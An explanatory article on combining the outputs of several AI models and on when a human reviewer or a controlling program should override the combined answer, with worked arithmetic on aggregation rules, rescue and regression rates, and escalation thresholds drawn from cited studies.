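# Human override of the combined output of several AI models

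## How several models' answers are combined and then overridden

Some AI systems put the same question to several models, merge the answers, and let a person or another program replace the merged answer before it takes effect. Developers merge answers because models make different mistakes, so a merged answer can be right where a single model would have been wrong. But merging also loses information and sometimes produces an answer worse than the ones that went into it, which is why these systems allow an override.

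Member models are the models whose answers are combined. An aggregation rule turns their answers into a single combined output. An override replaces the combined output with a different answer. The final output is the answer the system gives or the action it takes, whether or not there was an override.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, tested such a system, without the override, on 100 research questions. One question was about insurance for investigative journalism in the Balkans. Three member models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, each answered it without web search or access to the others' answers. A fourth model, Grok 4.6, merged the answers in two steps. It first wrote an analysis of their claims, agreements and conflicts, and of what to leave out. A separate call to the same model then wrote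 the combined output from that analysis, without access to the original answers.

According to the analysis, neither Hiscox nor Chubb could be called the best insurer without comparing their policy wordings. The combined output therefore gave conditional advice on buying cover instead of the ranking a reader might have wanted. It also contained repeated doubts about whether €15,000 would pay for a comprehensive package. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 4 on each item of a checklist. On the budget item, Gemini and Claude each scored 4 and the combined output scored 1.

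The last step in this example is hypothetical, because nobody in the study replaced anything. Suppose an editor at a news organisation is the reviewer, the person who may override the combined output. The editor finds the combined output unhelpful on the budget, reads the member models' answers and replaces it with Gemini's passage, which becomes part of the final output. This is a rescue if Gemini was right about the budget and the combined output was wrong, and a regression if the reverse is true. The checklist score can't be used to tell which happened, because it measures fit to a rubric and Wu and colleagues did not check the answers against outside sources. The override rate is the share of questions on which someone or something replaces the combined output.

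### Aggregation rules

The rule for combining answers can matter as much as the choice of models. Suppose five models, A to E, each estimate the probability that a lease lets the tenant leave early. A and B estimate 0.60, C 0.55, D 0.05 and E 0.10, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. On past questions of this sort, A, B and C were each right 60% of the time, D 80% and E 70%.

| Aggregation rule | Calculation | Combined output |
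|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 yes, 2 no | Yes |
| Weighted vote | 1.22 for yes, 2.23 for no | No |
| Average | 1.90 ÷ 5 = 0.38 | No |
| Weighted average | 0.25, with the same weights as the weighted vote | No |
| Unanimity | The members differ | None |

For the two votes, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Code each yes as +1 and each no as −1, add them up, and take the sign of the total, breaking a tie at random. The weighted version multiplies each vote $X_i$ by a weight that depends on $p_i$, the member's accuracy:

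$$\hat{Y} = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i X_i\right), \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The logarithm comes from Bayes' rule. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and the members err independently, each yes vote multiplies the odds of a yes by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each no vote divides them by it. Taking logs turns the product into a sum. A model that does no better than a coin flip gets a weight of zero. Model D, at 80%, gets 1.39, which is more than A, B and C combined. Under independence, no other rule makes fewer errors. The table uses the same weights to average probabilities for convenience, but the proof covers only votes.

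A plain majority is the best rule when all members are equally accurate, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025). It also shows that the weighted rule beats every individual member unless one member's weight is at least the sum of all the others'. In practice, measuring each member's accuracy requires past questions of the same kind with known answers.

A majority vote can match human judgment more often than any single model does. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models judged whether the final answer in a conversation about images meant the same as a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human verdict on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. The eleven were unanimous on only 27.8% of the conversations, so the vote had to resolve disagreements in most of them.

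Combining models by vote works less well when their errors are not independent, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the models share. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a test of model judges on fact-checking claims where the evidence conflicts. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. On one dataset, a single judge wrongly took a side in 84.0% of the conflicting cases, and a majority of three judges did so in 88.7%. In 71% of those cases all three took a side, so there was no dissent to count. A second dataset showed no difference between the panel and the single judge. The largest improvement came from adding "conflicting" to the permitted verdicts, not from changing the number of models.

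Even when the members disagree, a vote discards their reasons. Model D may be the only one to identify a clause forbidding early departure, and if it is outvoted 3–2, the combined answer omits the clause. If the system reports only the winning answer, the reviewer also can't tell a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 vote. Averaging keeps some of the strength of each estimate but hides the split. No member in the example gave an estimate close to the average of 0.38, yet five estimates of 0.38 would have produced the same number. A reviewer might reasonably accept 0.38 if all five members agreed on it, but want to investigate if they were split.

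CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, includes the unanimity rule in the table's last row, which accepts a result only when all the models produce it. Because this rule often produces no result, the system needs either a default (what it does if the reviewer does nothing) or an escalation, which sends the case to a reviewer. The pattern also allows an operator to read the models' outputs and make the final decision. When there is no combined output to replace, the operator is aggregating the outputs rather than overriding a result.

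Long written answers can rarely be put to a vote, so many systems have a further model, often called the "chairman", combine them into a synthesis. Wu and colleagues measured how much of the members' answers the synthesis kept, counting a checklist item as covered if a judge model gave it at least 3 out of 4. The synthesis covered 99.1% of the items that all three members had covered, 85.7% of those that two had covered, and 51.1% of those that only one had. It therefore omitted, or diluted too much to count, about half of the items that only one member had covered, and a point that only one model noticed may be the one that matters.

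The combined output also covered 21 (2.3%) of the 933 items that no member had covered. The writing model may have added some of this material from its own memory, since nothing in the set-up prevents it. It could also have joined partial answers from two members that each half-met an item, so the figure doesn't prove invention. Either way, a reader can't assume that every statement in a synthesis appeared in a member's answer.

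The best member, Claude Opus 5, averaged 70.52 points alone, and the combined outputs were not clearly better at 70.98. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.69 to 1.61. Choosing the highest-scoring member answer to each question, which would require knowing the scores in advance, would have given an average of 72.35. The combined output outscored even that answer on 42 of the 100 questions, so a reviewer who dislikes a combined output cannot count on finding a better answer among the members.

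Instructions to the synthesising model may limit the damage. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 specialised agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper. Three agents with competing goals (practical relevance, mathematical rigour and a good story) debate the research plan. The synthesis must state their conflicts openly and resolve them, rather than just count votes. The paper reports better plans than a single planner produced, but this is based on experience building the system, not a controlled comparison.

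### Councils on the market

The best-known system of this type is llm-council, a small web application that anyone can run. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, began it as a weekend project and released it in November 2025. According to his description, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), the program sends a query to several models, asks them to review and rank each other's work, and has a chairman model write the final response. VentureBeat reports that the default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with Gemini 3 as chairman. The members see each other's answers anonymously, and the chairman receives the question, the answers and the rankings.

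Karpathy used it to read books and disagreed with the members' rankings. They kept ranking GPT-5.1 highest, while he found it too wordy and preferred Gemini's condensed answers. This is one user's taste and isn't evidence about accuracy, but it shows that a person who can read the members' answers can judge them differently than the members do. The workflow VentureBeat describes ends with the chairman's text. It has no step for accepting, editing or rejecting that text, no user roles that could make one person the reviewer, and no audit log. A user who disagrees can ignore the answer, or edit the configuration file to change the members for later queries.

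Perplexity, the AI search company, launched a commercial version called Model Council in February 2026. It runs a query on three models at once, for example Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and a separate model reviews the responses, resolves conflicts where it can and writes one answer. CIOL reports that this answer marks where the models agreed and where they diverged. *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (Design Compass, 2026) relays Perplexity's reasoning that agreement justifies moving faster and disagreement signals a need to check. Disagreement is a good reason to check, but agreement justifies moving faster only as far as the models' errors are independent, and in the fact-checking result above they weren't. Neither outlet mentions any control for replacing the answer, so the user again seems able only to ignore it.

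Microsoft uses a similar name, Council, for a different design. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, presents Council as one of two multi-model modes in its Researcher agent. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report, and a judge model adds a cover letter on where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes alone. Microsoft's help page tells users to choose one report or combine insights from both. Because the cover letter doesn't replace the reports, the user makes the final selection and has little to override. A reader with time to read both reports avoids much of the loss that comes with synthesis, but has to do any merging themselves.

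### Who steps in, when, and how far the change reaches

In Microsoft's other mode, Critique, software does the job the editor did in the insurance example. One model drafts a report, and a second model checks its sources, completeness and citations and writes an improved version before the user sees anything. The second model is a controlling program, meaning software that can replace an output. A classifier, a verifier or a fixed rule can also fill this role. Critique works on one model's draft rather than a merged answer, but a controlling program can also replace the result of a vote.

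*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tests something close to that, with several agents solving mathematics problems. A majority vote always fails when the majority is wrong and a minority is right. In such cases on a set of school-level problems, an ordinary model judge chose the right answer 6.70% of the time. AgentAuditor, a program that examines the evidence at the points where the rival solutions diverge, did so 65.35% of the time. On competition problems, AgentAuditor's lead was much narrower, at 81.82% to 72.73%. The method of checking therefore matters a good deal, and a second model with a general instruction to judge may add very little.

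Unlike a human reviewer, a controlling program can check every case at once. But a program alone isn't human oversight under the working definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Software may support these people but not replace them. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

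The definition covers AI systems in general, but it extends naturally to merged answers. The word "deliberate" sets a demanding condition. Gaube and colleagues want an organisation to assign the role explicitly and train whoever holds it, which matters more where the law requires oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. They also say that to intervene, a person needs to understand that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. A Perplexity subscriber who dismisses a doubtful answer may well have that understanding, but the product gives them little control, and nobody has assigned them the oversight role.

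A reviewer can override the combined output before or after it takes effect. When approval is required before release, the system holds the output until the reviewer accepts or replaces it, so a slow reviewer delays the answer. When the reviewer intervenes afterwards, the output takes effect first and the reviewer may correct it later. A slow reviewer then leaves a wrong answer in place for longer, and some actions, such as a payment or an injection, are hard to reverse. Steering a system while it works differs from an override because the human redirects what the agents do next and leaves them to produce a new output, rather than supplying the answer. Abdelmoneum and colleagues, for example, aim for at most ten human interventions of this kind between hypothesis and draft paper.

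An override also changes only one case. In the radiology example that Gaube and colleagues use, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report changes one patient's record. A clinical lead who suspends the tool for certain conditions blocks its right answers for those conditions as well as its wrong ones. A designer who retrains the model after noticing that its performance is drifting may prevent future errors, but does not help a patient whose report was already wrong. Combining several models allows some easier repairs of this kind, such as dropping a member, changing the weights or appointing a different chairman. In llm-council, swapping a member takes a one-line edit to a configuration file, which does not change an answer already on the screen.

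## What an override gains and loses

An override changes one case, so the effect of many overrides on accuracy comes down to counting them. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, give the formula. For N cases with O overrides, of which R are rescues (wrong to right) and D are regressions (right to wrong),

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{R-D}{N} = \frac{O}{N}\left(\frac{R}{O}-\frac{D}{O}\right)$$

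The override rate is O/N. The rescue rate, R/O, and the regression rate, D/O, are shares of the overrides, not of all cases. They can add up to less than 100%, because an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

Suppose an ensemble (the member models together with their aggregation rule) answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A reviewer overrides 60 of the combined outputs. Of these, 35 are rescues, 15 are regressions and 10 replace one wrong answer with another. Accuracy rises by (35 − 15) / 1,000, or two percentage points, from 90% to 92%. The longer form of the formula gives the same result by multiplying the override rate (6%) by the difference between the rescue rate (58.3%) and the regression rate (25%).

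The accuracy figure doesn't show the 15 regressions. Twenty rescues and no regressions would also have produced 92%, and a hospital would probably prefer that result, since no patient would lose a correct answer.

### The break-even condition

The rescue rate describes overrides that have already happened. To judge whether a reviewer will help on other cases, it is more useful to look at wrong and right outputs separately. Let a be the accuracy of the combined output, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and d the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. A share 1 − a of all outputs is wrong, so rescues make up (1 − a)c of all cases. Regressions make up ad. Overriding raises accuracy only if the rescues are the larger share:

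$$(1-a)\,c > a\,d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{c}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. It is 3 at 75% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The reviewer in the example corrected 35 of 100 wrong outputs and made 15 of 900 correct ones wrong, so c is 35%, d is 1.67% and their ratio is 21, well above the 9 for 90% accuracy.

Reitich (2026) derives the same condition in *Correction and Corruption* and points out that it sets a hard limit, because c cannot exceed 1. If an ensemble is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers makes the results worse, even if they correct every error.

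Reitich's experiment used two single models, not an ensemble. Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and got 83.8% right. It then solved them again with a worked solution from Mistral, another model, in its prompt. This time it corrected 32 wrong answers but made 114 right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Mistral had more errors to correct and received solutions from a more accurate model. With Llama's solutions in its prompt, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, as it corrected 263 wrong answers and made 10 right ones wrong.

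Reconsidering answers can lower accuracy even when each wrong answer is much more likely to be corrected than each right answer is to be made wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested single models that reconsidered their own answers without new information. On 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of 6.4. But it had started with more than eight right answers for every wrong one, so it corrected 122 answers, made 159 wrong and lowered its accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

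### Why better ensembles are harder to improve

The table uses the same reviewer as the example (c = 35%, d = 1.67%) and varies only the ensemble's accuracy. Rescues and regressions are expected counts per 1,000 cases.

| Accuracy before | c/d must exceed | Rescues | Regressions | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 82.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 35 | 15 | 92.0% |
| 95% | 19 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 95.2% |
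| 99% | 99 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 97.7% |

This reviewer stops helping once the ensemble's accuracy reaches about 95.5%. An organisation that upgrades its models without changing its review process could therefore make a useful process harmful, even if its reviewers perform as well as before.

The table probably overstates how well a reviewer would do, because the errors left in a better system tend to be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), three older models tried to correct their own mistakes. The most accurate model, at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its mistakes, while the two weaker models corrected 26.8% and 29.1% of theirs. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and a reviewer with outside knowledge may do better than a model rereading its own work.

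Voting has a similar effect, because it removes isolated mistakes and leaves mostly shared ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Someone reviewing that vote would often see a solid majority for the wrong answer.

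### When some errors cost more than others

The condition so far gives a rescue and a regression equal weight. Zhang's more general formula multiplies the harm from regressions by a weight λ, so that overriding helps only if

$$\frac{c}{d} > \lambda\,\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If a regression is three times as bad as a rescue is good, the requirement at 90% accuracy rises from 9 to 27. The reviewer in the example, at 21, no longer meets it, because 35 rescues minus three times 15 regressions is a net loss of 10. Weighting regressions more heavily than rescues may be reasonable where people have already acted on the combined output, or where an organisation must answer for an error its own employee introduced. Zhang's formula also subtracts the cost of producing the revision, and a reviewer's time would be subtracted in the same way. Zhang's experiments weighted regressions and rescues equally and did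 not include this cost.

The cost of an error often depends on its direction. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied an ensemble of three statistical models that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. In their illustrative scenario, missing a warm day costs 100 units and a false alarm costs 3. Ignoring the 1-unit cost of an expert review, changing "safe" to "too warm" saves 100 units if the change is right and costs 3 if it is wrong. That change lowers the average cost if it has more than about a 3% chance of being right, whereas changing "too warm" to "safe" requires about a 97% chance.

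The same costs determine when a review is worthwhile. Yu and colleagues calculate that, if the reviewer never errs, a "safe" prediction is worth reviewing once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "too warm" prediction once that chance exceeds 33%. Overriding can therefore lower accuracy and still be the right policy, if it prevents a few serious errors while adding many minor ones.

### Replacing a majority vote with a program's answer

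Ma and Zhang counted rescues and regressions on 150 competition mathematics questions. They used three open models (R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B) separately, not as an ensemble. Each model answered every question 16 times, and its most frequent answer became the vote. An override method then produced eight more responses. If at least k of them agreed on a different answer, that answer replaced the vote. Ma and Zhang tried every k from 5 to 8.

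The study compared three sources for the extra responses: the same model reasoning through the question again, the same model writing Python programs to compute the answer, and a different model, called the helper, supplying its own reasoning.

The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When a vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 responses in 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%). A method that only chooses among existing answers therefore can't correct more than about 43% of the errors. Programs and helpers can produce a right answer that was missing from the 16, but they can also introduce a new wrong one.

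The next table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each helper row averages three pairs of models.

| Source of the eight responses | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

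At k = 5, programs produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring a sixth program to agree removed all the regressions and only reduced rescues to 2.59. More reasoning by the same model overrode only 1.0% of votes at k = 5 and none at k = 7 or 8, mostly because the new responses confirmed the old vote or split among several answers.

At k = 5, the more accurate helpers made 9.04 rescues and about 0.4 regressions per 100 cases. The less accurate helpers made about 1.2 rescues and 2.4 regressions. Their 95% interval for the net effect includes zero at every k, so it is uncertain whether their overrides produce a net gain or a net loss.

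Letting a good helper override another model can raise accuracy, but these results do not establish an advantage over using the stronger model alone. At k = 5, letting Qwen3-30B override R1-8B raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%. But Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.2% with 16 responses, and 84.0% with only the eight it had contributed to the combination. Anyone with access to both models could have saved computation by dropping R1-8B. In the most favourable pairing, Qwen3-30B overriding gpt-oss-20b scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, with an interval of −0.7 to 4.4.

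A majority vote among different models often fails to beat the best single model. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority beat its strongest member in 9.95% of trios on one benchmark, 4.68% on a second and 0.61% on a third, even though every trio included a member that correctly answered some question the strongest one got wrong. An override that improves on a vote may therefore only recover accuracy the vote lost, so a fair comparison includes the best single model as well as the combined output.

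Ma and Zhang's strictest settings provide little evidence about how reliable overrides are. When all eight responses had to agree, programs produced overrides on only eight of the 150 questions. The more accurate helpers changed the vote on five questions, and the less accurate ones on two. Among overrides by the more accurate helpers, the share that were rescues fell from 84% at k = 7 to 54% at k = 8, but five questions are too few to show that unanimity makes overrides less reliable. Programs caused no regressions at k = 6 and above, but that doesn't prove they are safe. With the responses fixed, raising k can only remove overrides, so regressions can't increase even if the remaining overrides are no more trustworthy.

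The study also covers only five mathematics contests and three open models, and only questions for which the archived responses allowed every method to be compared. Many questions people ask an ensemble, such as which insurance to buy, have no answer that a short program can compute.

### Controlling programs that pick their cases

Ma and Zhang applied one agreement rule to every question. Other controlling programs are designed to detect which votes are wrong, and their results depend heavily on how often they intervene.

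*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a true ensemble. Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic debated 1,754 questions and then voted. They split 2–1 on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 (25.5%) of those. When another model, GPT-4o, read the debates and ruled on the split votes, it made 70 right changes and 94 wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. A small statistical classifier made only 48 changes, 39 of them right, and accuracy rose by 1.71 percentage points. The classifier's inputs included which models had changed position, how often they endorsed each other's reasoning, and GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments.

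The break-even condition explains the difference. By the paper's count, the split votes contained 2.9 right majorities for every right minority. GPT-4o was 2.2 times as likely to overturn a wrong majority as a right one, which wasn't enough, while the classifier was nearly 13 times as likely. The classifier's gain may be somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues tuned a threshold for each dataset on the same predictions they scored. The best single threshold for all the datasets gave a gain of 1.08 points.

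A checker can also do well in a test on known errors and still make the system worse. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models plan disaster-response tasks. They sampled many plans from one model at a time and took the most frequent one as the result of the vote. A verifier with the specifications of the planning tools then chose among the top three. Where the vote was wrong but a correct plan was in the top three, the verifier found it in 90 of 181 cases, compared with 66 expected from guessing. But across all the contested votes, it also overturned 175 correct ones. Restricting the verifier to close votes removed much of the harm but produced no reliable gain. When they set the cut-off for a close vote on some runs and tested it on others, the net result was a loss of one case.

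A checker's overall accuracy can be equally misleading. In a diagnostic experiment that needed the answer key, Shu (2026, *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*) replaced one of seven votes with a verifier's verdict. On questions that a single vote decided, a strong verifier raised accuracy by 24.2 points, but with the two models' roles swapped, the substitution lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. In a small coding test, a verifier that was right 87% of the time overall was right on only 36% of the 14 contested cases. The 11.2-point loss shrank to an insignificant 0.9 points when Shu counted votes for actual answers, as a deployed system would. Still, c and d need to be measured on the cases where an override is possible. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that reviewing a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the ensemble on that set.

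*UTS at PsyDefDetect* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a University of Technology Sydney system that made very few overrides and put each one through several checks. Galat and Rizoiu entered the system in a competition to identify psychological defence mechanisms in emotional-support conversations, using nine possible labels. The combined output came from a council of agents in several roles, all running on one model family, Google's Gemini 2.5. Three separately trained Qwen models supplied most of the evidence for changing that output.

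Builder agents scanned all 472 of the council's predictions and proposed corrections. A critic agent with separate access to the data tried to refute each proposal. A regression guard, an ordinary program with fixed rules, then rejected any set of corrections that did not meet the required standard of evidence. Earlier versions of the system only issued warnings when the evidence for an override was weak, and both the human operators and the agents ignored them.

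The final version made 16 overrides. Nine corrected a wrong label, four replaced a correct label with a wrong one, and three changed one wrong label to another. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 67.4%, and macro-F1, the competition's official score, rose from 0.382 to 0.406. Macro-F1 weights every label equally, however rare, and the council's most common mistake was choosing the most frequent label. A version with 75 overrides had a macro-F1 of 0.367, lower than the council's score with no overrides.

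The council was easier to improve than Ma and Zhang's votes in two respects. It was right only two-thirds of the time, so c/d had to exceed only about 2. For 96% of its errors, the right label was already among the candidates, so the override stage mainly had to choose well among them. The evidence for exactly 16 overrides is weak because the team scored nine versions on the competition's test set and kept the best. Some of the improvement may be luck on those 472 cases.

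### What programs and reviewers can each verify

A program can carry out checks that no reviewer would have time for, such as trying every possible combination in a counting problem. To test whether running the code mattered, Ma and Zhang asked gpt-oss-20b to predict the outputs of programs it had written. The predictions led to no overrides, while running the programs led to 15, on five distinct questions, and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. The sample is small, but it suggests that running the code contributed something the model's reasoning could not.

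Programs can also apply a precise rule to every case. In the disaster-planning study, one program checked whether the steps of each plan fitted together and matched the tools' declared inputs and outputs. It corrected six of the selected plans and spoiled none, while the verifier corrected 90 and spoiled 175. But the program's checks were narrow, so a plan could pass all of them and still send the wrong image to the tool that maps landslides.

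Code can have the same defect, because, as Ma and Zhang note, a successful run doesn't show that the program solves the original problem. A reviewer who can't repeat the calculation can still compare the program with the question, and might notice that it counts ordered pairs where the question asks for unordered ones. Reviewers can also recognise that a question has more than one reasonable reading. He et al. attribute three of their classifier's nine wrong changes to such questions, where a person could have asked what the questioner meant.

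A reviewer may also have facts the system lacks. In the insurance example, the editor could ask a broker what €15,000 would buy, whereas a program could only have checked the members' arithmetic. None of these experiments measured how often people use such advantages, or how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. The accuracy formula applies to both people and programs, but a program's values of c and d can't be used for a reviewer.

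Some systems use a program for routine checks and a person when the program gets stuck. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that can block a coding agent's actions. After three blocks in a row, the user has to approve actions manually.

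## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

Reviewers rarely have time to check every output, so most systems need a rule for which ones to escalate. An early rule was to run two AI systems in parallel and call a person when their outputs differed. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues at MIT, 2019) tested this rule on images and on steering.

The image experiment used two long-outdated classifiers, ResNet-50 as the main system and VGG-16 as the second. Their top answers differed on 23.3% of the test images. ResNet-50 alone was wrong on 25.2% of images, and combining the two models lowered the error rate only to 24.4%. Sending the disputed images to a person lowered it to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% when the same number of random images were sent. When an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the top five guesses, the error rate fell from 8.0% to 2.8% with review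 of the disputed images, and to 6.2% with review of random images.

No person reviewed the images. Fridman and colleagues assumed that the reviewer was always right, so these figures are a best case. The remaining 10.7% are images to which both models gave the same wrong label, about one in seven of the images they agreed on.

In the steering experiment, the main system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, and the second was a neural network trained on recordings of Tesla cars. A program added up the differences between their steering angles over one second and raised a flag if the total passed a threshold. The flags predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether either the driver or Autopilot would end automated steering within five seconds. But half of the test data came from the moments before such events, which are rare in ordinary driving, and half from ordinary driving. If false alarms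 were roughly as common as misses, the program would flag about one in ten seconds of ordinary driving.

Neither experiment involved overriding a combined output, because the second system was used only to flag possible problems. In an ensemble, the same models can produce the combined answer and show where they disagree.

### Five ways to select cases

A person who reviews every output has a chance to catch every error, but may also override right answers by mistake. The reviewer in the earlier example lowers accuracy on any group of outputs that is more than about 95.5% right. Skipping the most reliable outputs can therefore raise accuracy as well as save time.

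Reviewing a random sample of outputs catches errors only in proportion to the sample's size, so a 5% sample catches about 5% of the errors. But it also gives an unbiased estimate of how often the unreviewed outputs are wrong. The other selective methods can't do this because the cases they pick differ systematically from the ones they leave out.

Selecting by stakes means reviewing, for example, every payment above a certain sum. It doesn't depend on the models detecting their own mistakes, so it can catch an error that all of them make. The drawback is that most of the reviewed outputs may be right.

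Choosing low-confidence outputs for review works well only if confidence tracks accuracy. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open models to rate their own confidence and found that the ratings tracked agreement among the models nearly as closely as they tracked the truth. Choosing outputs on which the models disagree requires no confidence ratings, but it is useful only if the models make different mistakes.

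### Setting a threshold from a review budget

Suppose an ensemble produces 1,000 outputs a day and a reviewer can check 60. The operator gives each output a risk score and sets the threshold at the score that 6% of the past month's outputs exceeded. New outputs above the threshold go to the reviewer. If the questions change, a different share of outputs will exceed the threshold, so the operator has to recalculate it regularly. Even then, a busy day can create a queue.

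Vote counts are too coarse for choosing which outputs a person reviews. Five members answering yes or no can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. If each member is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, 25.6% of votes split 3–2. At 1,000 outputs a day, escalating all of these would send the reviewer 256 cases on average, more than four times the daily limit of 60. The operator therefore has to rank the 3–2 splits by a finer score or pick 60 of them at random.

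The score should also reflect how serious an error would be. With the river-temperature losses (100 units for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm), a "safe" prediction with a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 2 units, while a "too warm" prediction with a 50% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 1.5. The reviewer should see the "safe" prediction first, even though it is much more likely to be right.

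### Looking beyond the vote count

In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) tried to distinguish 3–2 splits with a strong minority from those with a weak one. Five agents ran on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, with different instructions, such as to play devil's advocate or verify each step. The agents answered separately and explained their reasoning, and the majority answer became the combined output.

When the vote wasn't unanimous, the same model read the five explanations and scored the disagreement on six features:

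- how much evidence the two sides shared
- how much new information the minority introduced
- how sound the minority's argument was
- how certain the majority sounded
- how complex the reasoning was
- whether the two sides diverged early, midway or only at the conclusion

A logistic regression fitted to questions with known answers then used these scores and the vote share to estimate the probability that the majority was right.

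Jiang compared the methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Across 2,750 questions from four benchmarks, this method averaged 0.802, the vote count 0.770, and the agents' stated confidence 0.724. A single model that read all five responses and gave its own answer with a confidence rating averaged 0.791.

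On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Jiang's method could release 65.6% of the majority answers without review while keeping 95% of the released answers right, compared with 40.4% for the vote count. The model that gave its own answers could release 91.2% of them at the same standard. Over 90% of its answers were right before any selection, which was not true of the majority vote. In this case, a better aggregation rule would have avoided more reviews than a better escalation rule. On StrategyQA, a harder set of yes-or-no questions, Jiang's method could release fewer than 1% of answers at that standard.

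A unanimous vote leaves no disagreement to analyse, so the method fills in fixed default values. Its AUROC on the unanimous StrategyQA votes was 0.59, little better than guessing.

People as well as models disagree on some questions, and these may need a human reviewer because the decision depends on values. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, studied this in content moderation. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-Nano, five perspectives: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. The model decided whether to keep or remove a comment from each perspective and wrote a justification each time. A program then converted the justifications to numerical vectors and measured their similarity.

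This approach sorted 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset into four groups. "Agreed" means at least four of the five decisions matched. Human disagreement is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Decisions | Justifications | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Agreed | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Agreed | Different | 197 | 0.34 |

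Wawer and Chudziak used the groups to predict which quarter of the comments had divided human annotators most. Their method's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in the votes and 0.68 for the difference between justifications alone. Three measures of a single agent's uncertainty scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A classifier trained on examples of human disagreement did about as well as their method, at 0.73. When all five agents had the same instructions, their method no longer did better than the difference between justifications.

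The grouping makes escalation more selective, since a rule that escalated every split would send 762 of the 1,000 comments to a person. The case for considering automation when the agents agree and give similar justifications is less convincing, because people disagreed about those comments more than about those where the agents agreed for different reasons. The group has only 41 comments, so this may be chance, but one would also expect it if similar reasoning sometimes reflects a shared error. The study measured human disagreement, so it can't show whether the method finds wrong decisions.

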